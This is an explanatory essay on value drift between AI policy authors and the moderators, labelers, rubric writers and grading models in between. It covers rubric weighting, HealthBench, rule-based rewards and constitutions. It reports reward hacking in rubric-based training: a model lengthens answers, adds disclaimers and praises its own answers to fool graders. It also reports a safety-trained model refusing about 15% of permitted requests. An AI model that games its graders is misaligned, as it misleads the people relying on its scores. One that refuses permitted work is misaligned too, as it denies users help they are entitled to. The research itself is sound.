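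Sabrina Ahmad (2019), in *Don’t Blame Your Indian Content Moderator*, argues that people often blame culture for problems caused by confusing policies. (Sabrina Ahmad and the Berlin researcher Sana Ahmad are different people.) Ahmad spent a year at the Oxford Internet Institute interviewing Indian moderators, executives at Indian vendors and policy specialists at global platforms in the United States, and found the charge of cultural bias "largely unsupported". An executive described three weeks of training that covered the client's culture, and a moderator described 80 to 90 pages of guidelines and a daily quality report. Ahmad also points out that critics apply a double standard, blaming complicated guidelines when Facebook's reviewers disagree about hate speech but blaming India when Indian moderators make mistakes.

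The double standard is a fair criticism, but it doesn't establish what caused the errors. Ahmad's article gives no error rates or number of participants, and a vendor's executive has a commercial reason to praise the training. Ahmad also concedes that training sometimes fell short on sexual content. One moderator at a large video platform said the company had dropped its Indian team because of different ideas about what counted as "sexy", and recalled thinking, "But she's got her clothes on." Max, who also worked on videos, described a canceled Indian team too, so the two accounts may refer to the same incident.

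"Culture" can also refer to a moderator's sense of what is decent or to a moderator's knowledge. Moderators in the Maghreb told Elswah and colleagues that they had to approve images that were immodest by local standards because the American platform allowed them. People can evidently set their own norms aside when they know the rule, which supports Ahmad. But a Tunisian moderator may not understand an insult in a Gulf dialect, and a clearer rule against insults won't help with that.

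Ahmad reports an error at YouTube that fits neither explanation neatly. According to a former moderator there, the Indian team allowed a video of schoolboys fighting because they took the boys for adults, although the rules prohibited footage of minors fighting. The rule was clear enough, but the moderators got a fact wrong, perhaps because they didn't recognize an American school or because teenagers' ages are hard to judge.

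In the bikini case, the two explanations probably depend on each other. Suppose the rule prohibited "sexually suggestive" pictures and its author never mentioned beaches because they seemed obviously harmless. A moderator who shares the author's background will supply the missing exception without noticing and find the rule clear, but a moderator from elsewhere may not. getAbstract quotes a passage in which Roberts traces MegaTech's policies to the "educated, economically elite" world of Silicon Valley. The people best placed to test the wording may therefore have been the least likely to find its gaps. On this reading, Max could be right about who would make the mistake, and Ahmad could be right that the wording should change.

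A platform could test this by giving American and Indian moderators the same pictures, first under the original rule and then with the added sentence "Ordinary swimwear is allowed." If the two groups disagreed under the original rule but agreed under the revised one, the missing sentence had caused the difference. Neither Roberts nor Ahmad had that kind of evidence. The Maghreb interviews provide modest evidence that unclear rules explain differences in decisions about decency. They don't provide such evidence for cases where a moderator lacks the language or local knowledge.

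### What carries over to training a model?

The scoring problem carries over most directly to data labeling, because it depends on how a vendor checks and rewards workers, not on what they review. Quality scores at image-labeling companies worked in much the same way. Time pressure is less certain to carry over, because a contractor on Project Lily who has to summarize a request and critique several responses presumably gets more than 19 seconds. Workers on other projects, however, have complained of unrealistic time estimates.

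Some safeguards in moderation have no obvious counterpart in labeling. Miguel had to name the rule that a post broke, so an auditor could tell a misreading from a lucky guess. A bare choice between two chatbot answers doesn't show which rule the labeler applied. A moderation decision also concerns one post, and the post's owner usually notices the removal and can often appeal. Each successful appeal returns a disputed case to the platform, where the policy team could learn from it. Nobody outside the project sees a label that favors a flattering answer. A user who gets bad advice from the trained model months later can complain, but can't trace the advice to that label or have the label reversed.

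Content moderation and data labeling overlap when platforms reuse moderators' decisions to train automated filters, as both Elswah and colleagues and Pidoux and colleagues report. An appeal may then restore a post without correcting the training data. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 100 beach pictures, ten owners appeal and eight get their pictures back. The filter still learns from all 100 wrong removals, or from 92 if the platform also corrects those eight decisions in its training data. Owners' appeals also reveal only wrongful removals, since owners don't contest decisions to leave their posts up.

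The same accuracy score can also mean different things in content moderation and in AI training. Two hypothetical vendors might each match the policy team's decisions on 95 percent of posts, with one making random errors and the other making all its errors by applying a mistaken rule about swimwear. Each would get 5,000 of 100,000 posts wrong, and the first vendor would be no better than the second for the people who wrote those posts. But a filter trained on the first vendor's decisions would average out most of the errors, while one trained on the second's would learn to remove beach pictures.

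## How do rubric designers change what a model is rewarded for?

One designer writes a rubric's criteria, and a grading model applies them to every answer. A mistake in the rubric therefore doesn't have to spread through a vendor's staff to have an effect, whereas a mistaken rule about swimwear does before it can bias a filter. The designer may be an expert, a vendor's employee or another model. Some labs derive criteria directly from their own policy, as in rule-based rewards, but the rubrics described here came from experts or models.

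### From a list of criteria to a reward

Rubric-based training usually works like this:

1. A designer writes a list of criteria for one prompt and gives each a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt.
3. A grading model checks each answer against each criterion and records 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call such yes-or-no rubrics "atomic".
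4. The weighted share of criteria that the answer meets becomes its reward.
5. Training makes answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely, and the others less likely.

If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and sⱼ is the 1 or 0 from the grading model, the reward is

R = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Step 5 compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so a criterion has no effect on what the model learns if all the answers meet it or all of them miss it.

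Some rubrics also contain penalties, which designers can score by subtracting points when an answer does something bad or by giving credit when it avoids doing so. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, scored the same answers both ways and got averages of 0.212 and 0.474. Both formulas rank answers to the same prompt in the same order, but a published rubric score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

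Rubrics have an advantage over ordinary labels because they put priorities in writing, where a policy author could read and correct them before training starts.

If nobody catches a mistake in a rubric before training, there are few later chances to catch it. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and went through the prompts five times, so each rubric scored about 80 answers. Labelers reading those answers might have asked why a dangerous one kept scoring highest, as OpenAI's labelers could in their chat room, but a grading model that returns only verdicts on the listed criteria can't report such a problem.

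### How one weight can reverse a ranking

The user in the earlier example has had heartburn most nights for a week. One short answer explains the likely cause, names a suitable medicine with the dose on the packet, and lists two warning signs. A longer one covers all of this and more, but also includes the false claim that pain spreading to the arm is a normal part of heartburn. That claim could lead someone having a heart attack to stay at home.

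The designer gives critical criteria 5 points, major ones 3 and minor ones 1.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the likely cause | 3 | Met | Met |
| Names a suitable medicine and the packet dose | 1 | Met | Met |
| Lists at least three warning signs that need a doctor | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests at least three changes of habit | 1 | Not met | Met |
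| Makes no false medical statement | 5 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | 13 in total | 9/13 = 0.69 | 8/13 = 0.62 |

The short answer scores higher. If the designer classes false statements as major instead of critical, the weight of that criterion drops from 5 to 3 and the total from 13 to 11. The long answer then scores higher, with 8/11 (0.73) against 7/11 (0.64). If the designer leaves the criterion out, the short answer scores 4/8 and the long answer, which is the dangerous one, gets a perfect 8/8.

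Both answers meet the first two criteria, so only the other three determine which one scores higher. The short answer scores higher if the weight on false statements is greater than 4, the combined weight of the warning signs and the changes of habit.

Policies often set priorities that a weighted sum can't easily reproduce. OpenAI's policy, for example, ranks accuracy above warmth, but in a weighted sum, enough minor criteria can outweigh any critical one. To ensure that a response with a false statement always scores below an accurate one, the designer would have to give accuracy more weight than all the other criteria combined. That would take more than 8 points here, and more than 75 in a rubric with 25 other criteria averaging 3 points each. A designer who labels accuracy "critical" and gives it 5 points may wrongly believe that the rubric preserves the policy's ranking.

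### What did a model learn from 12,956 criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI's labels in 2019, studied reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a model-generated collection. They ran the training twice for each subject, once with a weak grading model and once with a strong one.

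The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, often gave answers credit for criteria they hadn't met. To measure this, the researchers had three stronger models check criteria that the grader had newly marked as met during training. In medicine, all three rejected 39 percent of these new credits early in training and 65 percent by the end. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. With the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. A typical error was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. These errors resemble a labeler's misreading of a guideline, but here a single grader made them throughout the training run, and training rewarded the answers that benefited from them.

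The strong grader did not solve the second problem, which was in the rubrics. After the medical run with that grader, the three strong models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

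To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts by what each item checked. Some items reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Others concern what an answer should avoid, such as errors or invented details.

| What the criteria check | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
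| **Something the answer should contain** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| **Something the answer should avoid** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

(The rows in bold are totals, and not every type of content has its own row. The remaining 1.1 percent of the weight fitted neither group.)

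The imbalance is understandable because a designer can list the facts that belong in an answer about anemia but not every possible mistake. As a result, the model here added a great deal to its answers, including far more disclaimers, and became slightly worse at avoiding what it should.

The answers also contained more incorrect claims as training went on. This seems to be mainly because they made more factual claims of every kind, as their average length rose from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, meeting more of the "should contain" criteria was correlated with the number of incorrect claims (0.20) but hardly at all with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01).

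Mahmoud and colleagues warn that these analyses are correlational and don't establish what caused the decline. They did not run the obvious test, retraining the model with more weight on errors, and they ran each training version only once.

The comparison without rubrics has a weakness too, because those judges also had a guideline: to "pay special attention to factual correctness" and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This may explain some of their preference for the original model. The priority is sensible for medical advice, but someone at Scale AI chose it, just as someone chose how to weight the rubrics.

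RubricHub has no policy author whose judgment could decide the question, so the study can't show value drift. But it does show that a small mistake by the designer can change what gets rewarded. Even if every item in such a rubric is reasonable, the total score can still favor an answer the designer would reject on reading it. The missing rule against copying had a similar effect in OpenAI's 2019 summarization project.

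### HealthBench: what did the doctors agree on?

HealthBench, a test of how chatbots handle health questions, has the best-known rubrics written by experts. OpenAI researchers developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*. It contains 5,000 conversations, some synthetic and others from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians wrote a separate checklist for each conversation. According to TechRound, the checklists contain 48,562 criteria in total, each worth up to 10 points or a penalty, and a grader based on GPT-4.1 applies them.

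HealthBench puts more weight on things to avoid than RubricHub does. Mahmoud and colleagues found that they account for more than a fifth of its total weight. When grading with a rubric and judging without one both produced a winner between the original and the trained model, the winner was the same for 58.5 percent of HealthBench prompts, compared with 27.8 percent for RubricHub. The penalties may explain part of this difference, but the two collections also have different questions and authors.

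OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians'. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed the data from that test, which contain 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 of the physicians on whether a particular answer met a particular criterion. Physicians who judged the same case disagreed 22.5 percent of the time. OpenAI reported agreement of 55 to 75 percent both between physicians and between physicians and the model. The grader's average F1 score was 0.709, near the top of the range for physicians judged against each other (0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic).

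How strict or lenient individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent depended on the particular case or was chance. Physicians disagreed on 28 percent of cases when the conversation left out information that someone could have asked for, but on only 13 percent when the medicine itself was uncertain or when nothing was uncertain. Even so, missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Nearly all the cases had just two graders, so the data often can't show which verdict was unusual.

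These figures are reassuring about the grader, but they measure agreement only on s, the part of the formula that records whether an answer meets a criterion. They don't show whether other physicians would have given the criterion the same weight, or included it at all. The test also covered only 34 shared criteria of the 48,562.

The rubrics themselves may need checking. HealthBench includes answers that physicians wrote, and *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that these answers don't score highly on the physicians' own rubrics. Perhaps the physicians wrote hurriedly, or expect more from a chatbot than from themselves. Or perhaps the rubrics reward more material than a good answer needs. A company that trains on such rubrics should decide which explanation it believes, because the model will learn to include whatever the rubrics reward.

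### What happens when models write the rubrics?

Paying physicians to write thousands of checklists is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it. Simply asking a model for criteria works badly. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o correctly picked the better of two answers to difficult questions 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric, and 42.9 percent with one it had written from the question alone. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) likewise found that models given no examples were poor at reproducing the physicians' criteria in HealthBench.

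A rubric written by a model can even reverse the experts' verdict. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so it favored an answer that assumed 3 percent and calculated from there. In effect, the model's rubric penalized admitting what one doesn't know, which the experts valued.

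Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics written by models and by experts on 1,147 pairs of answers. Seven grading models picked the answer people preferred 47 to 60 percent of the time with their own rubrics, and 73 to 85 percent of the time with the experts'. The gap was largest on safety questions. The researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. They also call a model's criterion a hallucination if it matches none of the experts' criteria, although some of these may be good ideas that the experts missed.

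Better methods give the model something to check its criteria against. In Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method from Shen and colleagues at Meta, a model reads the question and eight sample answers and proposes criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The method then discards criteria that repeat others or that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. Finally, a formula reduces the weight of criteria whose results tend to agree, so that one idea isn't counted several times. With these rubrics, GPT-4o chose correctly 73.3 percent of the time.

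That is a large improvement, but the method replaces two of the designer's decisions with statistics. The weights depend on how criteria overlap, not on how much a company cares about them. The filter treats whatever the stronger model does more often as better.

Rubricon, a method that the vendor Handshake AI published in October 2026, relies on a similar filter. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for gaps, partly by writing bad answers that the rubric might fail to catch, and adds criteria to fill them. Last, it deletes misleading criteria. One test is what Tkachenko and colleagues call the strong–weak edge:

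edge = share of strong answers that meet the criterion − share of weak answers that meet it

Rubricon deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, where the edge is the share of strong answers that meet the criterion minus the share of weak answers that do. Suppose a company wants short replies to simple questions, and a draft rubric includes "uses fewer than 100 words". If two of five strong answers and all three weak ones meet this criterion, its edge is 0.4 − 1.0, or −0.6, and Rubricon deletes it. The rubric then no longer rewards brevity because the strong model happens to be wordy, even though nobody at the company decided that brevity doesn't matter.

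Rubricon also deletes criteria that a weak or evasive answer could meet. In one published example, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend who has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe. The first draft of the rubric contained a criterion against reassuring the user that it was safe to manage the situation at home. Rubricon removed it as "shallow", along with several other warnings about what not to do. These deletions brought the rubric's ranking of eight answers much closer to the physicians' ranking.

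Deleting the criterion makes sense for comparing competent answers, because a criterion that every answer meets can't separate them. When the rubric is used as a reward, the criterion has no effect while the model behaves well, but it would matter if some answers began telling people to stay at home. Removing it saves a little computing but takes away a safeguard. The rest of the rubric may still cover the danger, since the first draft also required answers to state explicitly that over-the-counter medicine wasn't enough.

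A third approach keeps adding criteria while the model trains. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that no designer can foresee what a model will learn to do. Some models, for example, have learned to praise their own answers, which fools graders into marking those answers as relevant. In their method, OnlineRubrics, a second model compares new answers with answers from an earlier version of the model in training. It turns the differences into weighted criteria and adds about eight to the prompt's rubric.

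Their example is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unnecessary detail about solubility. Both get full marks until the second model detects the difference. This resembles the criteria drift described earlier, in which people discovered their standards by grading, but here a model makes the discovery instead of a person.

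Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that a complete list of true criteria exists and that the rubric contains part of it, with the right weights. The error in the direction of each training step is then at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria:

error ≤ c × Σ |weight of each missing criterion|

Here c depends on the model in training. Adding a true criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. Adding a criterion that the policy author would reject would introduce a new error, and the result doesn't cover that case. So the argument depends on the second model knowing which criteria belong on the list, which is what's in question.

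Training on human-written rubrics gave a win rate of 46.4 percent on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judges the answers. Adding criteria during training raised it to 55.0 percent, while rubrics written entirely by a model gave 39.5 percent. With a correction for answer length, the added criteria raised the win rate only from 28.0 to 30.4 percent, so longer answers probably account for much of the uncorrected gain.

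The method also produces more rules than a policy team could read. In the general-purpose dataset, people had written 15,528 criteria for 1,500 prompts. At about eight new criteria per prompt and three passes through the data, the second model would have written some 36,000 more, many of them presumably similar. Some were the kind of fix that RubricHub's rubrics needed, such as a criterion against listing too many things. But each new criterion and weight is a small policy decision that training applies immediately.

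### What does "alignment with expert rubrics" measure?

Tkachenko and colleagues report that Rubricon's rubrics are better "aligned" with expert rubrics than those of any other method they tested, with a score of 0.428 against 0.393 for Shen and colleagues' method. To calculate this, they collected answers to each task from eight models, ranked them once by the generated rubric and once by the experts' rubric, and compared the rankings. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

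ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and opposite ones −1.

A score of 0.428 can still reflect serious disagreement. Suppose a generated rubric keeps seven of the eight answers in the experts' order but moves the experts' favorite from first place to seventh. The favorite's rank changes by 6 and six other answers' ranks change by 1, so Σd² is 42 and ρ is 0.5, which is higher than Rubricon's average. But two experts who wrote rubrics separately wouldn't produce identical rankings either. Without a figure for how well experts match each other, it is hard to tell how much room for improvement is left.

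The larger difficulty is that the policy author wrote neither the expert's rubric nor the generated one. A physician can say whether adrenaline is the right treatment for an allergic reaction, but how a chatbot should balance completeness against brevity in an emergency is partly a medical question and partly the company's decision. An expert's rubric combines both kinds of judgment in one set of weights, so a generated rubric that matched it perfectly would copy both.

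An imperfect match tells the company even less. Suppose that on one task the experts' ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking the policy author would give, and a generated rubric has a correlation of 0.43 with the experts'. If a and b are these two correlations, the correlation between the generated rubric and the author must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

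or between about −0.20 and 0.89. The generated rubric could be closer to the author than the experts are, or it could lean slightly the other way.

Training results don't settle the question either. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a model on Rubricon's rubrics for HealthBench prompts. It scored 0.739 on new prompts, while a model trained on rubrics from Shen and colleagues' method scored 0.708. Both were scored against the physicians' criteria, so the difference shows that the first model learned more of what the physicians had rewarded.

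Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review and improve generated rubrics. A physician reviewing a rubric can remove a wrong dose or add a missing warning. But unless the company has told the physician how it ranks accuracy, brevity and caution, the reviewed rubric will still reflect a ranking that isn't the company's.

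## What preserves the author's intent, and can a lab do without the people in between?

A company can tell its rubric reviewers how it ranks accuracy, brevity and caution, but it still has to check whether they understood. OpenAI and Anthropic have used measures that keep people in the chain and check what each of them passes on, as well as measures that try to shorten the chain by training the model from the text of the policy.

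### Which safeguards protect which hand-off?

Most of the advice on safeguards comes from people who run labeling projects. For the Bloomberg guide, Tseng and colleagues asked workshop participants to rate possible practices, then wrote up the highest-rated ones. The guide therefore records the opinions of experienced people and doesn't compare projects that followed the advice with projects that didn't.

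| Safeguard | Hand-off it protects | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels written by the policy author | All of them together, from author to labeler | OpenAI compared labelers with its researchers in 2020 and agreement rose, but much else changed too | The author's time, and new cases at regular intervals |
| One owner for the guideline | Policy to guideline | Practitioners' advice | Delays, and nobody to catch the owner's own misreadings |
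| Review of the vendor's notes | Guideline to vendor's training | Practitioners' advice; Anthropic said it had never seen Surge's website list | Reading time |
| Log of rulings on hard cases | Vendor's staff to labeler | Practitioners' advice | Writing up each ruling, and relabeling when one changes the rule |
| Route for labelers' questions | Labeler back to the author | One of several changes OpenAI made in 2020 | Staff time, and less independent labels |

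Tseng and colleagues recommend that gold cases make up at least 5 percent of the work, that they look like any other item, and that managers replace them regularly. This can take less time than it sounds. Suppose 100 labelers each judge 1,000 chatbot responses, 50 of which are gold cases. If the policy author labels 200 gold cases at five minutes apiece, that takes about 17 hours, and an average of 25 labelers see each case.

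Managers can sort the results by labeler to find people who need retraining, but sorting by case is a better way to find value drift. If 23 of the 25 labelers give the same wrong answer to one case, they probably learned it from the guideline or the vendor, and retraining them individually would miss the cause. The author may also have mislabeled the case, which is worth checking first.

Giving the guideline one owner keeps it consistent when several people suggest changes. Tseng and colleagues suggest choosing the manager who runs the labeling, and having coworkers watch that manager label a few items before drafting starts. In a chatbot project, someone from the policy team should watch too. A short pilot then tests the guideline. Several testers label the same items independently, and where their answers differ, the manager asks each tester how they read the guideline. Testers who agree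 may still share a misreading, so the policy author should label the pilot items too.

A review of the vendor's notes catches only what the vendor wrote down. Tseng and colleagues advise managers to put any training beyond the guideline in writing or on video, which leaves a dated record. A recording of Ali's briefing in Sofia would have let the client compare the translation with its own PDF.

The log of rulings is most useful when a correction goes beyond the guideline. Tseng and colleagues want managers to consider then whether the guideline should change. The client who rejected the roadside grass labels would have had to write down the distinction between dry grass and gravel. Dates in the log also let the company find labels made before a ruling, although relabeling them may be expensive.

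Answering labelers' questions can interfere with the other checks. Tseng and colleagues want labelers to set a difficult item aside, ask a manager directly and get a written answer, for example within 24 hours. But they make an exception for projects that need each labeler's independent judgment, because the manager's answer would influence it. A company can avoid this conflict by recording the labeler's initial label before anyone replies. It then keeps an independent label and still learns that the guideline has a gap.

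The vendor's contract can undermine all of this. Tseng and colleagues note that paying per item may encourage speed, while a flat rate with quality targets may encourage accuracy. A labeler under a per-item contract has little reason to stop and ask a question.

### How much can outsiders check?

Even in academic research, where publishing methods is the norm, most authors don't release the instructions their labelers used. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 on natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. Of the 2,667 labeling tasks the papers described, they reported how researchers recruited labelers for 90.4 percent and how many items were labeled for 86.0 percent. Guidelines were available for only 34.1 percent of the tasks, and the papers said anything about labelers' training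 for only 18.7 percent.

A Gemini model extracted these details from the papers. On a smaller set of papers that people had also coded, it matched the final human codes 79.9 percent of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. Even people found it harder to code whether a guideline was available than to code most other details, so the 34.1 percent is approximate. It may also be too high for the field, because the researchers searched for papers whose titles and abstracts mentioned annotation. Annotators may have received training in some of the studies that didn't report any.

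AI companies disclose less, and the amount has fallen over time. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) checked the published documentation of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions. These included who chose the values, how labelers should rank them when they conflict, and how the company selected and trained its labelers. For three of the six families, the documentation contained no statement of who chose the values. Only the InstructGPT team had released its guidelines as a document, although Anthropic's researchers had published excerpts and screenshots of theirs in 2022.

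Chalkidis found no information on how many labelers companies used for recent models or how they trained them. Chalkidis suggests that companies may be protecting trade secrets, that their reports now focus on new capabilities, and that companies rely more on data written by models. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it covers only what the companies published. It also ends in September 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic published their current policies. Those policies are long and public, but outsiders still can't check whether labelers received the same rules unless the labelers' instructions leak.

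Kunilovskaya and colleagues also want researchers who use models as labelers to report the exact model, the prompts and the decision rules. This would matter even more for methods that train a model from the policy's text, because their prompts largely serve as the guideline.

### From a constitution to rules a grader can check

Anthropic introduced the first well-known method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, the constitution, and had a model use them to improve and compare responses. The results became training data alongside human labels. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's published constitution for Claude drew partly on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With this method, a model rather than a vendor's labelers had to interpret "harmless".

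In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) object that a principle telling the model to choose the less harmful response leaves it "a large amount of discretion to decide what is harmful". They wanted to give the model instructions as detailed as those for a human labeler.

They had also had trouble with human labelers. Safety rules were hard to convey, and where the instructions were vague, labelers could fall back on their own biases. In one experiment, some labelers ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was no help to users elsewhere. One more sentence in the instructions might have prevented this, so it probably counts as value drift. Fixing the problem after labeling could mean relabeling the data or collecting more.

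Mu and colleagues add that a set of labels can fail to convey the instructions even if each label is correct. The data must include examples of every instruction, in proportions that teach the reward model the intended behavior. If the data contains many correct refusals of dangerous requests but few harmless requests that resemble them, a reward model may learn to favor refusing both.

Their alternative, rule-based rewards, works like this:

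1. Researchers divide the policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language".
2. They decide how combinations of these statements should rank. For a request the model must refuse, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above doing what the user asked.
3. A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response.
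4. A formula adds these probabilities, each with a weight, to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. A program chooses the weights by trying to make the better of two responses score at least 1 point higher. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal 0.2 and a judgmental one 0.5, and the grader estimates the probability that they are judgmental at 0.05 and 0.95, respectively. A weight of −1.5 on "judgmental" changes the scores to 0.125 and −0.925, so the polite refusal now leads by 1.05. The researchers set the ranking and the program looks for weights that produce it, whereas the designer of an ordinary rubric sets the weights and may get an unintended ranking.

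To test the method, members of the research team who knew the policy well judged responses from three models without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Training data and rewards | Responses without forbidden content | Permitted requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

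The model trained on human safety labels was the safest, but it refused about 15 percent of the requests it should have answered. The labelers had worked on similar prompts for months and had detailed scoring guidelines, so inexperience probably wasn't the cause. They may have been stricter than the researchers intended, or the mix of examples may have taught the model to refuse too much. Mu and colleagues don't report a case-by-case comparison of the labels with their own judgments, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

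Which model is best also depends on the policy author. Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into a single score that weights them equally. The model trained with rule-based rewards scores 97.1, the model with no safety training of its own scores 95.8, and the model trained on human safety labels scores 91.7. But an author who considered one dangerous response worse than ten needless refusals would prefer the model trained on human labels.

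The rules also helped after a policy change. When the researchers added them to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, the new model was safer and refused 10 percent fewer permitted requests. A company could use rules this way to correct for an old guideline without relabeling all the data labeled under it.

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment later in 2024, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model learns the text of the safety rules and practices reasoning about how the rules apply to a request. Chalkidis explains that a model generates the examples of reasoning, so people don't have to write them by hand.

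### What do OpenAI and Anthropic do now?

None of these methods has clearly replaced human labelers. In September 2026, hundreds of contractors on Project Lily were still rating ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had trained its models to follow its safety policies, but Chalkidis found no explanation in the report of whether or how it had used human labels. In its 2025 documentation for Claude 4, Anthropic mentions outside platforms whose workers select preferred responses.

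Anthropic has changed its constitution a great deal since 2022. The earlier version focused on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), while the January 2026 version relies more on judgment in each situation. Anthropic wrote the newer version mainly for Claude to read, gives reasons for the values in it, and treats it as "the final authority" with which all other training should agree.

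Claude still doesn't learn from the constitution alone. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks the people who work on training Claude "to understand and reflect the constitution's vision". These people are intermediaries, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes some of their work. They train the model on documents about the constitution, on model-written examples of good responses to difficult questions, and in a wide range of simulated tasks that reward good behavior.

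A constitution that gives reasons helps interpreters with new cases more than a list of rules would, but it is harder to check whether a response follows it. Two people can quickly agree on whether a refusal contains an apology, while they may argue at length about whether it showed good judgment.

### Can a model follow a guideline better than a labeler?

Models label text much better when they are given guidelines that people wrote for other people. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) tested how well three models marked the names of diseases and other medical terms in research abstracts, using the guidelines people had followed to label the same abstracts. On a collection of disease names, GPT-5's F1 score rose from 0.46 with a short prompt to 0.73 with the full guideline, Gemini's from 0.40 to 0.63, and DeepSeek's from 0.31 to 0.55.

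The models presumably had a working definition of disease, but they lacked this project's conventions, such as whether to label a disease name that only describes a gene. A company that replaces its labelers with a model therefore still needs someone to work out such conventions and write them down.

Kim and colleagues also tried to automate revising the guideline. The model labeled ten abstracts, and software compared its answers with the human gold labels to find the most common kind of error. The model then explained the error, wrote a general rule to prevent it and added the rule to the guideline. In one run, the first new rule reduced one kind of missed disease name from seven cases to one, but it also made the model label some phrases it should have left alone. On 100 other abstracts, the revised guidelines typically raised the F1 score by only 0.01 to 0.03.

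The original guideline helped these models far more than the revisions did. The revisions also depended on gold labels from people, because without them the model would have had no errors to explain. In an experiment with a Llama model as the labeler, He and colleagues had found that guidelines made little difference. But they measured the general abilities of a chatbot trained on the labels, while Kim and colleagues measured whether the labels matched the project's own conventions. The second measure is closer to value drift, although finding disease names is a much narrower task than judging a chatbot's honesty.

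Turning a policy into rules is harder for a model than following a finished guideline. In *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025), a system based on language models extracted rules from four documents, including parts of the European Union's AI Act and a US law on medical privacy. The system covered 55 percent of the passages that people had marked as containing rules in the AI Act, and 71 to 76 percent in the other three documents. On details such as conditions and exceptions, the average similarity between its rules and the people's was only 0.24 to 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match.

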